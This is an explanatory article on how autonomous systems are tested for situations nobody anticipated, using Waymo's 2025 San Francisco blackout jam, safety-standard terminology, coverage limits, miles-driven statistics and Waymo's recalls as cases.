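# Testing autonomous systems against unanticipated situations: methods, coverage and what counts as enough

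## What an unanticipated situation is: the San Francisco blackout and the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal and chooses its own actions in an environment it does not control. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, and delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer are others. Developers first test these systems against situations they can list, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a sensor covered in ice. The systems must also act in situations that nobody listed, which are often combinations of ordinary events that nobody had thought about. Safety engineers have developed many partial methods for testing how systems handle them.

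The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is a good case for learning the basic terms. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to answer a regulator's questions about it, so an unusual amount of detail is public.

### The blackout, hour by hour

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

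Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. In some cases the software sends a request to a person on Waymo's remote assistance team to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car stays where it is until the answer arrives. These assistants do not drive the car; they give advice, which the software can use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

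The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours little went wrong. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM the confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

According to the filing, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the area over those eleven hours. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times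 and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026.

Accounts differ on why the trouble started at five and not at noon. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the cellular network had failed and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's later account attributes the delay to the backlog of requests. In KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*, Brad Templeton, who once worked at Waymo, suggested that human drivers eventually stopped taking turns properly at the dead lights, the cars' software could not interpret their behavior, and all the cars requested help at once. His explanation is partly guesswork, but it fits the timing.

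Rough arithmetic also suggests that the average load was not big enough to swamp the team. Suppose the cars made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension and requested confirmation at each one. That is about 20 requests a minute, so if each takes a minute to answer, 20 assistants can keep up. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and the assistants also covered other cities. A surge or bad queueing could still have swamped them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary written within days of the event, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might require freeing another first.

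Waymo already knew about each step in this sequence. It had a rule for dark traffic signals, it had designed the confirmation requests itself, and it said the arrangement had worked in smaller outages. But it had not prepared for hundreds of cars with the same software relying on the same pool of people in the same hour, while the drivers around them behaved oddly.

### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted tested

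Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and the company can also mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that it can now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars at dark lights need not contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company told the city that it had also set up a way to rank operational problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

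These repairs address blackouts, but critics wanted companies to prepare for other emergencies too. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have stopped the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argued that regulators should now require some proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, both wanted extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Koopman also suggested to Axios that Waymo hold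 mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

Some of this had been foreseen. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, said on KQED that the city had been asking every driverless car company about such emergencies for six years. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads obstructed by the vehicles themselves, conditions close to those of 20 December. Templeton, however, was surprised, because Waymo has teams whose job is to imagine the worst and simulate it. Templeton thought they had not realised that requests would surge.

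These accounts are compatible because whether a situation was anticipated depends on who was supposed to anticipate it. People outside the company had described the danger in general terms, but as far as the public evidence shows, nobody had turned it into a test that specified the number of cars, requests per minute and assistants. In testing, a situation is unanticipated if the developer neither designed for it nor tested it as a whole, even if somebody else had warned about it.

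Templeton also said that programmers fix a mistake once they have learned from it. That is probably true of blackouts, but the next jams had other causes. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked the state to require proof that such fleets can handle large-scale incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

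### The basic terms

Koopman's distinction between the cars and their management raises the question of where the system ends. The car alone did roughly what its designers intended, but the system failed if it also includes the remote assistants, the software that queues their work and the managers who can suspend the service. ISO 21448, the international standard for this kind of problem, supports the wider definition. It covers remote assistance and communication with a back office wherever they can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a safety hazard (ISO, 2022).

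The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. In driving, it is usually called the operational design domain (ODD) and includes conditions such as road type, weather and traffic events. Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic signal. The length of the queue for remote assistance is also a condition, but it is easy to leave out because it is not a feature of the road or weather. An operator can shrink the domain when it doubts the system. Waymo did this on 23 November 2026, when it stopped rides in the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, as reported in ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

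A *scenario* describes how a situation unfolds over time. Testers write scenarios at different levels of detail, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives an example. A *logical scenario* contains ranges, such as a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. A *concrete scenario* fixes every value, say 45 km/h and 4 km/h, and a simulator can run it. For the blackout, a logical scenario might let the share of dark signals run from 1 to 100%, the number of the company's cars in the area from 1 to 1,000 and the wait for an answer from two seconds to twenty minutes. If the tester writes the scenario for a single car, the number of cars is not a parameter, and no values for the other parameters will reproduce what happened on 20 December.

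An *edge case* is an uncommon situation that a system still has to handle. People disagree about what the term covers. Cummings told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case, since "California loses power all the time." The disagreement is partly about whether to measure rarity per trip or across a fleet. A blackout is rare for one car on one trip, but close to certain over a few years for a fleet that drives every day. Developers can also know about an edge case in advance, so the term does not mean the same as an unanticipated situation.

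The *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue its task. For cars, ISO defines it as the driver or the system either carrying on driving or bringing the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard vocabulary should set a minimum requirement for this condition, because otherwise a car that stops in a live traffic lane may qualify. According to Tumlin, the companies had told the city that in an earthquake their cars would stop wherever they were and wait for rescue. This can be a sensible fallback for one car, since other drivers can go round it, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same part of town block traffic.

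An *oracle* is the rule or procedure that decides whether the system passed or failed a test. Tumlin complained that the industry had defined safety as avoiding collisions, which makes stopping always a good move. An oracle that checks only for collisions would pass a car that stands in a junction for ten minutes with an ambulance behind it. The Utilities Commission instead counts any stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that the total also includes ordinary congestion, and that in some cases only an expert's review could establish whether the car had needed help. The objection is self-interested but reasonable, and it shows how hard it is to write even a simple oracle that separates good behaviour from bad.

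*Coverage* is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what the set is. The blackout combined four conditions: dark signals, erratic human drivers, slow answers from the assistants, and hundreds of the company's cars in one district. A developer who tests each condition by itself has covered all four conditions but only four of the sixteen possible combinations, since each condition can be present or absent. The twelve untested combinations include the one that jammed the streets, in which all four conditions were present.

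### Emergent situations and emergent behaviour

Engineers use "emergent" both for things that happen to a system and for things the system does. An *emergent situation* is something that happens to a system. It is a state of the world that arises from the interaction of events, people and machines, and that nobody anticipated as a whole when designing or testing the system. On 20 December, it was the combination of dark streets, confused drivers and overloaded assistants.

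*Emergent behaviour* is a property of a system, or of several systems together. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020), a paper on testing by simulation, defines it as functionality or characteristics that depend on the relationships between the parts rather than on individual parts, with no component failing. Moylan distinguishes three kinds. Simple emergence is predictable, as when wings, engine and controls together produce flight. Weak emergence is expected in general, but nobody can derive it from the parts. Moylan's example is a traffic jam in which every car works. Strong emergence comes as a surprise, either in a test or, worse, in service. The backlog of requests and the robotaxis that blocked one another were emergent behaviour, apparently of the strong kind for Waymo.

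Either can occur without the other. A lone car that comes upon a flooded street, a fallen tree and a stranger waving it towards the pavement is in an emergent situation, though it may respond exactly as its designers would expect. Wang describes a video in which three Waymo cars blocked a quiet residential street after two of them appeared to have touched and the third seemed to stop because it had sensed the others. The street was ordinary, and the trouble came from the cars' reactions to each other.

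Moylan adds that cars running the same software will tend to respond alike to a strange condition, so an undesirable response can appear across the whole fleet at once. Human drivers differ, so the same condition causes problems for only some of them.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. SOTIF concerns dangers that arise when nothing is broken, because the system's sensors or algorithms are not good enough or its specification has a gap. A specification gap fits the blackout well. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with a triggering condition.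 Waymo's specification required the car to wait for an answer, and the blackout was the triggering condition that made waiting dangerous.

The standard sorts scenarios into four classes, based on whether anyone has identified them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples here come from the blackout.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | One car at one dark signal, with an assistant free to answer | A citywide blackout on 21 December 2025, before Waymo had changed anything |
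| Unknown | A strange combination that nobody has thought of and the cars would handle well | The same blackout on 19 December 2025, the day before it happened |

A scenario can change class. An unknown scenario becomes known when analysis, simulation or an incident such as the San Francisco blackout reveals it. Changing the system or narrowing its operating domain can then make a known hazardous scenario harmless. An engineering change can also make a harmless scenario hazardous. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days on the road, and they became a hazard as the fleet grew.

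Testing against unanticipated situations targets scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. Birkemeyer and colleagues describe the standard's aim as making this set as small as possible and then judging whether the *residual risk*, the danger that remains after testing, is low enough for release. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but provides no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they will occur.

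## Why no test method is generally accepted

Developers have many test methods, and certification requires some tests. But engineers have not agreed on a method that provides sufficient evidence that a system will cope with situations nobody anticipated.

### What practitioners and researchers report

The most direct evidence comes from people who do the testing. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine of them, each from a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. The interviews, of about an hour each, covered how the companies test driverless vehicles, what makes testing difficult and how they decide when to stop. The researchers identified 13 challenges in four groups.

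| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; scenario databases that are less varied than real traffic |
| Fidelity | Differences between simulation and reality; the difficulty of testing perception; software that behaves differently once it is in the car |
| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that nobody can reproduce; data that are hard to retrieve; limited time and equipment |
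| Judging the evidence | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for systems that learn from data; a lack of public benchmarks |

The interviewees knew how to add scenarios, such as by mining road data or generating new combinations with AI, but none reported an established method for telling when a collection was comprehensive or realistic enough. They relied on a mix of requirements, measurements, experience and deadlines. Two described a "data saturation" criterion, which allows a release once the cars have driven enough and still behave as expected. One of the two, a system analyst in Sweden, added that it is hard to know how much driving is enough.

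The study can't show how common any practice is, because it had only nine participants and seven of them came through the researchers' own contacts. It is better evidence that no accepted method exists, since at least one of nine specialists, most of them at large companies, would probably have heard of one.

Published research offers many ways to look for failures but very few ways to decide when to stop testing. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker, who proposed 12 questions about testing, half of them about completeness. The two questions they rated most important were how to test an "end-to-end" system, which relies on one learned model in place of separate modules for seeing, planning and steering, and how to argue that the testing was complete. The researchers screened 1,389 papers and found 16 relevant to how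 to test such a system, all mainly about generating critical scenarios, and one relevant to completeness. The search covered only end-to-end driving.

Researchers also lack a common vocabulary. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 papers on coverage-based testing published by August 2019. Such testing needs a coverage criterion, a rule that defines what the tests have to exercise. Twelve of the papers didn't explicitly name a criterion, so the reviewers had to infer one. They concluded that researchers were using different terms for the same procedures and found no standard testing procedure for self-driving vehicles.

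That review is old for such a fast-moving field, but later statements are similar. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) was written on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronic engineers. It concludes that autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of situations for exhaustive testing to be the main way of showing that they work correctly. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop with 30 participants, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still ask how many tests are enough and what meaningful coverage would look like. They list standard terminology and shared benchmark cases as goals for the next ten years. The two documents are not fully independent, because three of the working group's nine authors also attended the workshop. IDA, a research institute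 that advises the US Department of Defense, similarly concluded that the usual sequence of tests for military systems cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision.

### The space of situations is open

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why designers will never foresee everything. People will invent new objects after the system goes on sale. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Successful products end up in places their developers do not know. Attackers look for weaknesses nobody prepared for. Known conditions combine in too many ways for anyone to check.

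Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Suppose a tester lists 30 conditions, each either present or absent, and a simulator needs one second for each combination. There are about a billion combinations, so one computer would take 34 years and a thousand computers 12 days. With 60 conditions, a million computers would need more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore run a selection, for instance by treating similar values as equivalent or by covering every pair of conditions. However, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that such techniques lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

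The number of combinations is the easier part of the problem, because computers get faster and many combinations are harmless or impossible. More computing power does not help with a condition that is missing from the list. Leahy and colleagues point out that developers cannot model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about. They add that the system may change the environment, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco when they blocked one another. Training and test data have similar gaps. Farrell and colleagues mention people carrying umbrellas, who may be underrepresented in the data, and new forms of road furniture, which cannot be in the data.

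### Often nobody has specified the right behaviour

A test needs a correct answer, and for many situations nobody has written one down. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify the actions (where and how to sweep), the things to remove (dust, hair) or the result (what the floor should look like afterwards). The developers would still need to know whether the robot may unplug a device in its way and how much risk of breaking something is acceptable. The paper also raises the question of what a valet-parking robot should do if a pet is asleep under a car, or if a person runs after the robot, shouting.

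Employers don't give human cleaners such instructions because they expect them to be reasonable. Leahy and colleagues consider reasonableness very difficult to turn into requirements. They also point out that detecting a problem does not determine the right response. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but somebody still has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

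Testers can recognize some failures, most obviously collisions, without a detailed specification. This is probably one reason why so much research concentrates on collisions. In less clear cases, two competent testers can watch the same run and disagree about whether the system passed. A Waymo car that waited at a dark signal during the blackout was following its specification, yet the regulator could count the wait as a stoppage. Companies that define failure differently will get different results from the same test method and will have trouble agreeing that it works.

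### Updates change the system under test

Test results describe one version of a system. Developers of driverless cars send out new software over the air, often with retrained models, so the evidence can go out of date within weeks. With conventional software, engineers can usually trace which parts a change affects and retest those, but retraining a neural network can alter all of its internal values, which makes it hard to say which old results still hold.

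The carmaker's staff asked how to build safety evidence that they could reuse across such updates, and rated the question 3.8 out of 5 for importance. Song and colleagues describe a tool, CoCoMagic, that searches for scenarios in which two versions of the software behave differently. Practitioners thought it could support their retesting, but it can find differences only in scenarios it can construct. A senior engineer in the UK also told Song and colleagues that, even before the car leaves the factory, a model can behave differently once engineers have converted it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer.

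The conditions a system operates in also change. Farrell and colleagues note that earlier test results can lose their validity when a system operates outside the assumptions behind them, even if its software stays the same. Waymo's confirmation requests are an example, because the change was in the size of the fleet.

### What code and requirements coverage miss

Software engineers have ways to measure how thorough their tests are. *Code coverage* is the share of the program's parts, such as its statements or branches, that the tests have run. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on a strict form of it. *Requirements coverage* is the share of the written requirements that the tests have checked. Both help find mistakes in what the developers built or wrote down, but neither can expose something they left out.

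*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) illustrates this with a car that has to overtake an over-wide vehicle. A simple overtaking program might have three branches: pull out if the oncoming lane is clear, wait if it is not, and move back in after passing. Three tests with ordinary traffic run all three branches, so code coverage is 100%. If the only requirement is that the car shall overtake only when the oncoming lane is clear, the same tests also achieve 100% requirements coverage. Then the car comes up behind a lorry carrying half a prefabricated house, which sticks out into the oncoming lane. The car pulls out and hits the load because the program has no variable for the width of the other vehicle.

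Both figures had reached their maximum despite the missing branch and the missing requirement, because they measure only the branches in the program and the requirements in the document. More tests of the same kind would therefore not help. This matters in practice because requirements coverage was the most common criterion in Tahir and Alexander's review, used by 12 of the 26 papers.

Neural networks make code coverage even less informative. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a test can activate every neuron in a network without including the situations that matter for safety. He argues that AI systems have no coverage criterion under which more numerous and more varied tests bring a corresponding gain in confidence. Hawkins and Alexander propose measuring *situation coverage*, the share of possible situations that the tests include, but someone must first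 define the set of possible situations.

### The objection that a written test is already anticipated

A more basic objection is that nobody can write a test for an unanticipated situation, because writing the test requires anticipating the situation. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) make a version of this objection in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*. After reviewing 45 papers and consulting practitioners from several industries, they concluded that the unpredictability of such situations makes it impossible, "by definition", to test even a subset of them.

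The people who write a test need not be the people who build the system, so the objection is too strong if taken literally. One team can build the system while another invents situations and keeps them secret, so that they are new to both the developers and the system. Secret tests become less useful once they are run, because developers will fix the failures they reveal and the situations are then known.

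Hawkins and Alexander also warn that testers may share the programmers' mistaken assumptions, in which case the tests would miss the faults those assumptions cause. They cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which several programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

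I think the part of the objection that survives is about sampling.

No list of all unanticipated situations exists, so testers cannot draw a sample from one and infer something about the rest, as a pollster can with a list of voters. Even if a car handles a thousand surprises that testers invented, this is weak evidence about how it will handle the surprises it meets on the road.

### Three replies

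One reply is that a search program can find combinations of conditions that the person who listed the conditions did not foresee. Given the separate conditions of the blackout, for example, a program might have produced the San Francisco jam. Hawkins and Alexander add that analysts who define a space of situations are less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes, because this is such an indirect way of writing tests.

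But people still choose the conditions and build the simulator. Practitioners in the interview study reported that simplified simulations can omit objects or effects that turn out to matter. In one of the workshop's case studies, experiments with a robotic arm for capturing space debris revealed gaps between requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation and what the physical hardware could do. An engineering manager in Belgium told Song and colleagues that the scenarios search programs generate can also be unrepresentative of actual driving. And even after a search finds fifty failures, the developer does not know how many remain.

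Another reply is to test a system's general ability to cope. Marron and colleagues reproduce a television picture from Japan in 2011 of motorists making U-turns in front of a tsunami. The drivers had probably never practised this, but turning round when they saw danger was enough. Marron and colleagues propose giving machines similarly broad rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A car could also copy other drivers. If its own lane is empty and the next one holds a long queue, its lane is probably blocked. Testers could then present many strange situations and check whether the rules work, without guessing which situations will occur.

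In a human driving test, the examiner sees only a small sample of situations and trusts the driver with the rest. This inference depends on the assumption that a driver who can handle a hard situation can also handle comparable easier ones. Sifakis reports that this assumption does not reliably hold for AI agents. A vehicle may get through a complex junction and then fail at a simpler one.

Broad rules also have to take effect at the right moment. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A rule for what to do when the system is uncertain will not help if the system assigns high confidence to its mistake. A rule that is sensible for one machine can also cause harm when a whole fleet follows it, as Waymo's rule about requesting help did during the blackout.

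Testers can also accept that some situations will remain unknown and estimate how often they will occur. An operator can record every unanticipated event and track whether new kinds keep appearing. If new kinds become rarer, fewer probably remain. The data saturation criterion from the interviews is an informal version of this idea.

Any such estimate assumes that the future will roughly resemble the record. Leahy and colleagues expect assumptions about the distribution of data to be wrong in most cases, and a new city, a software update or a larger fleet can each make the record a poor guide. Waymo's record of smaller outages, for example, would have been little help in predicting what happened on 20 December. A rate also doesn't describe the events behind it, so engineers can't tell from it what to repair. Collecting direct evidence that accidents are very rare takes a great deal of operation,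 and Leahy and colleagues point out that an unverified system would have to be in use for all that time. Somebody must also decide what rate of dangerous surprises is acceptable. The Swedish analyst, who had worked on driverless vehicles for nine years, thought that this might take ethical, legal and organisational judgement as well as engineering.

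## What miles driven can and cannot show

One way to test for unlisted situations is to drive the cars on public roads and count what goes wrong. Testers don't have to think up the situations, because they arise in traffic at roughly their natural frequency. This works well for common kinds of harm, but rare kinds require an enormous distance, and counting crashes reveals little about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

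### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose that a car has the same small probability p of killing someone in every mile it drives, and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than p, a tester needs a distance so long that a car with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

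(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to American traffic. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. For that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The distance also depends on the confidence the tester wants. It rises to 422 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

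A car that drives 275 million miles without a death probably has a death rate no higher than the human average. A good car may still fail this test, since one with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. After a single death, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and that cars as safe as the average human driver would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would cause fewer deaths per mile. Injuries are much more common than deaths. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure distance for injuries is only about 4 million miles.

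RAND concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the cars went on sale. When RAND reached this conclusion, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. Developers can shorten the work in simulation, for instance with importance sampling, which makes rare dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the results for the increased frequency. Waymo has meanwhile accumulated the miles in passenger service.

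### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets (all roads except freeways) with a benchmark it derives from police reports on human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
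|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles only by coincidence, and the cars have not passed the zero-failure test. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were involved in about 183 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, including about three with a serious injury or a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistically meaningful comparison. RAND's figure is also national and includes freeways, lorries and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

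The formula also assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles. Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases and more than one generation of hardware. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 was in general use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put the fleet's driving that autumn at about two million miles a week, so the release accumulated around 15 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, the strongest claim the formula would support is a rate of at most 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the human rate. Engineers may have good reasons to think that successive releases are similarly safe, but the formula does not provide them.

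The record does support a conclusion about average safety. On surface streets in these five areas, Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human-driven cars would have been over the same distance. Chance is not a plausible explanation. At the benchmark rate for human drivers, there would have been about 1,024 injury crashes, compared with the actual 183, and about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with three. Three is few enough that luck could have played a part, but even if the expected number were nine, the reduction would still be 84%.

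The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They were in nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own researchers built the benchmark, and some of their choices favour the company. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of American injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. Waymo concedes that this national estimate may not fit these cities. The adjustment makes only a modest difference, since without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

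Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted people and old cars. The age of the cars probably explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human-driven cars of recent model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Waymo can't make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, and neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow.

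Koopman has often pointed out that Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo accepts this but offers indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal kinds that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains none.

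Koopman and the law professor William Widen also argue that fewer casualties overall would not make a car acceptably safe if it drove negligently or shifted risk onto vulnerable people such as children. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature that kept the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move the car.

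More than 100 million miles of earlier driving could not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when a new prediction method was combined with an old courtesy feature. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated the cars' software between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall, which is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

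The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This violation looked like the earlier ones from the roadside, but it had a different cause, so repairing the courtesy feature could not have prevented it.

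On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which reviews whether a recall's remedy was adequate and is not a finding of fault. NHTSA reported that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as the website Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

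None of this lowers Waymo's score in the crash comparison, because the recall involved no collisions. Dividing by miles also makes the problem look small, since twelve citations in roughly 15 million miles is less than one per million. A parent would want to know how often the cars fail when they meet a bus that is loading children, but the recall report does not say how many times they met one. If these encounters were rare, the cars could have failed in a large share of them with little effect on any per-mile figure.

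### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo also filed recalls in 2026 over flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic by hand.

| Situation | Recall filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Update finished on 17 November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
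| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Update finished on 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development; no freeway trips meanwhile |
| Officers directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November 2026 |

The construction-zone recall began with six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to software that sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software, started to resume freeway trips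 on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

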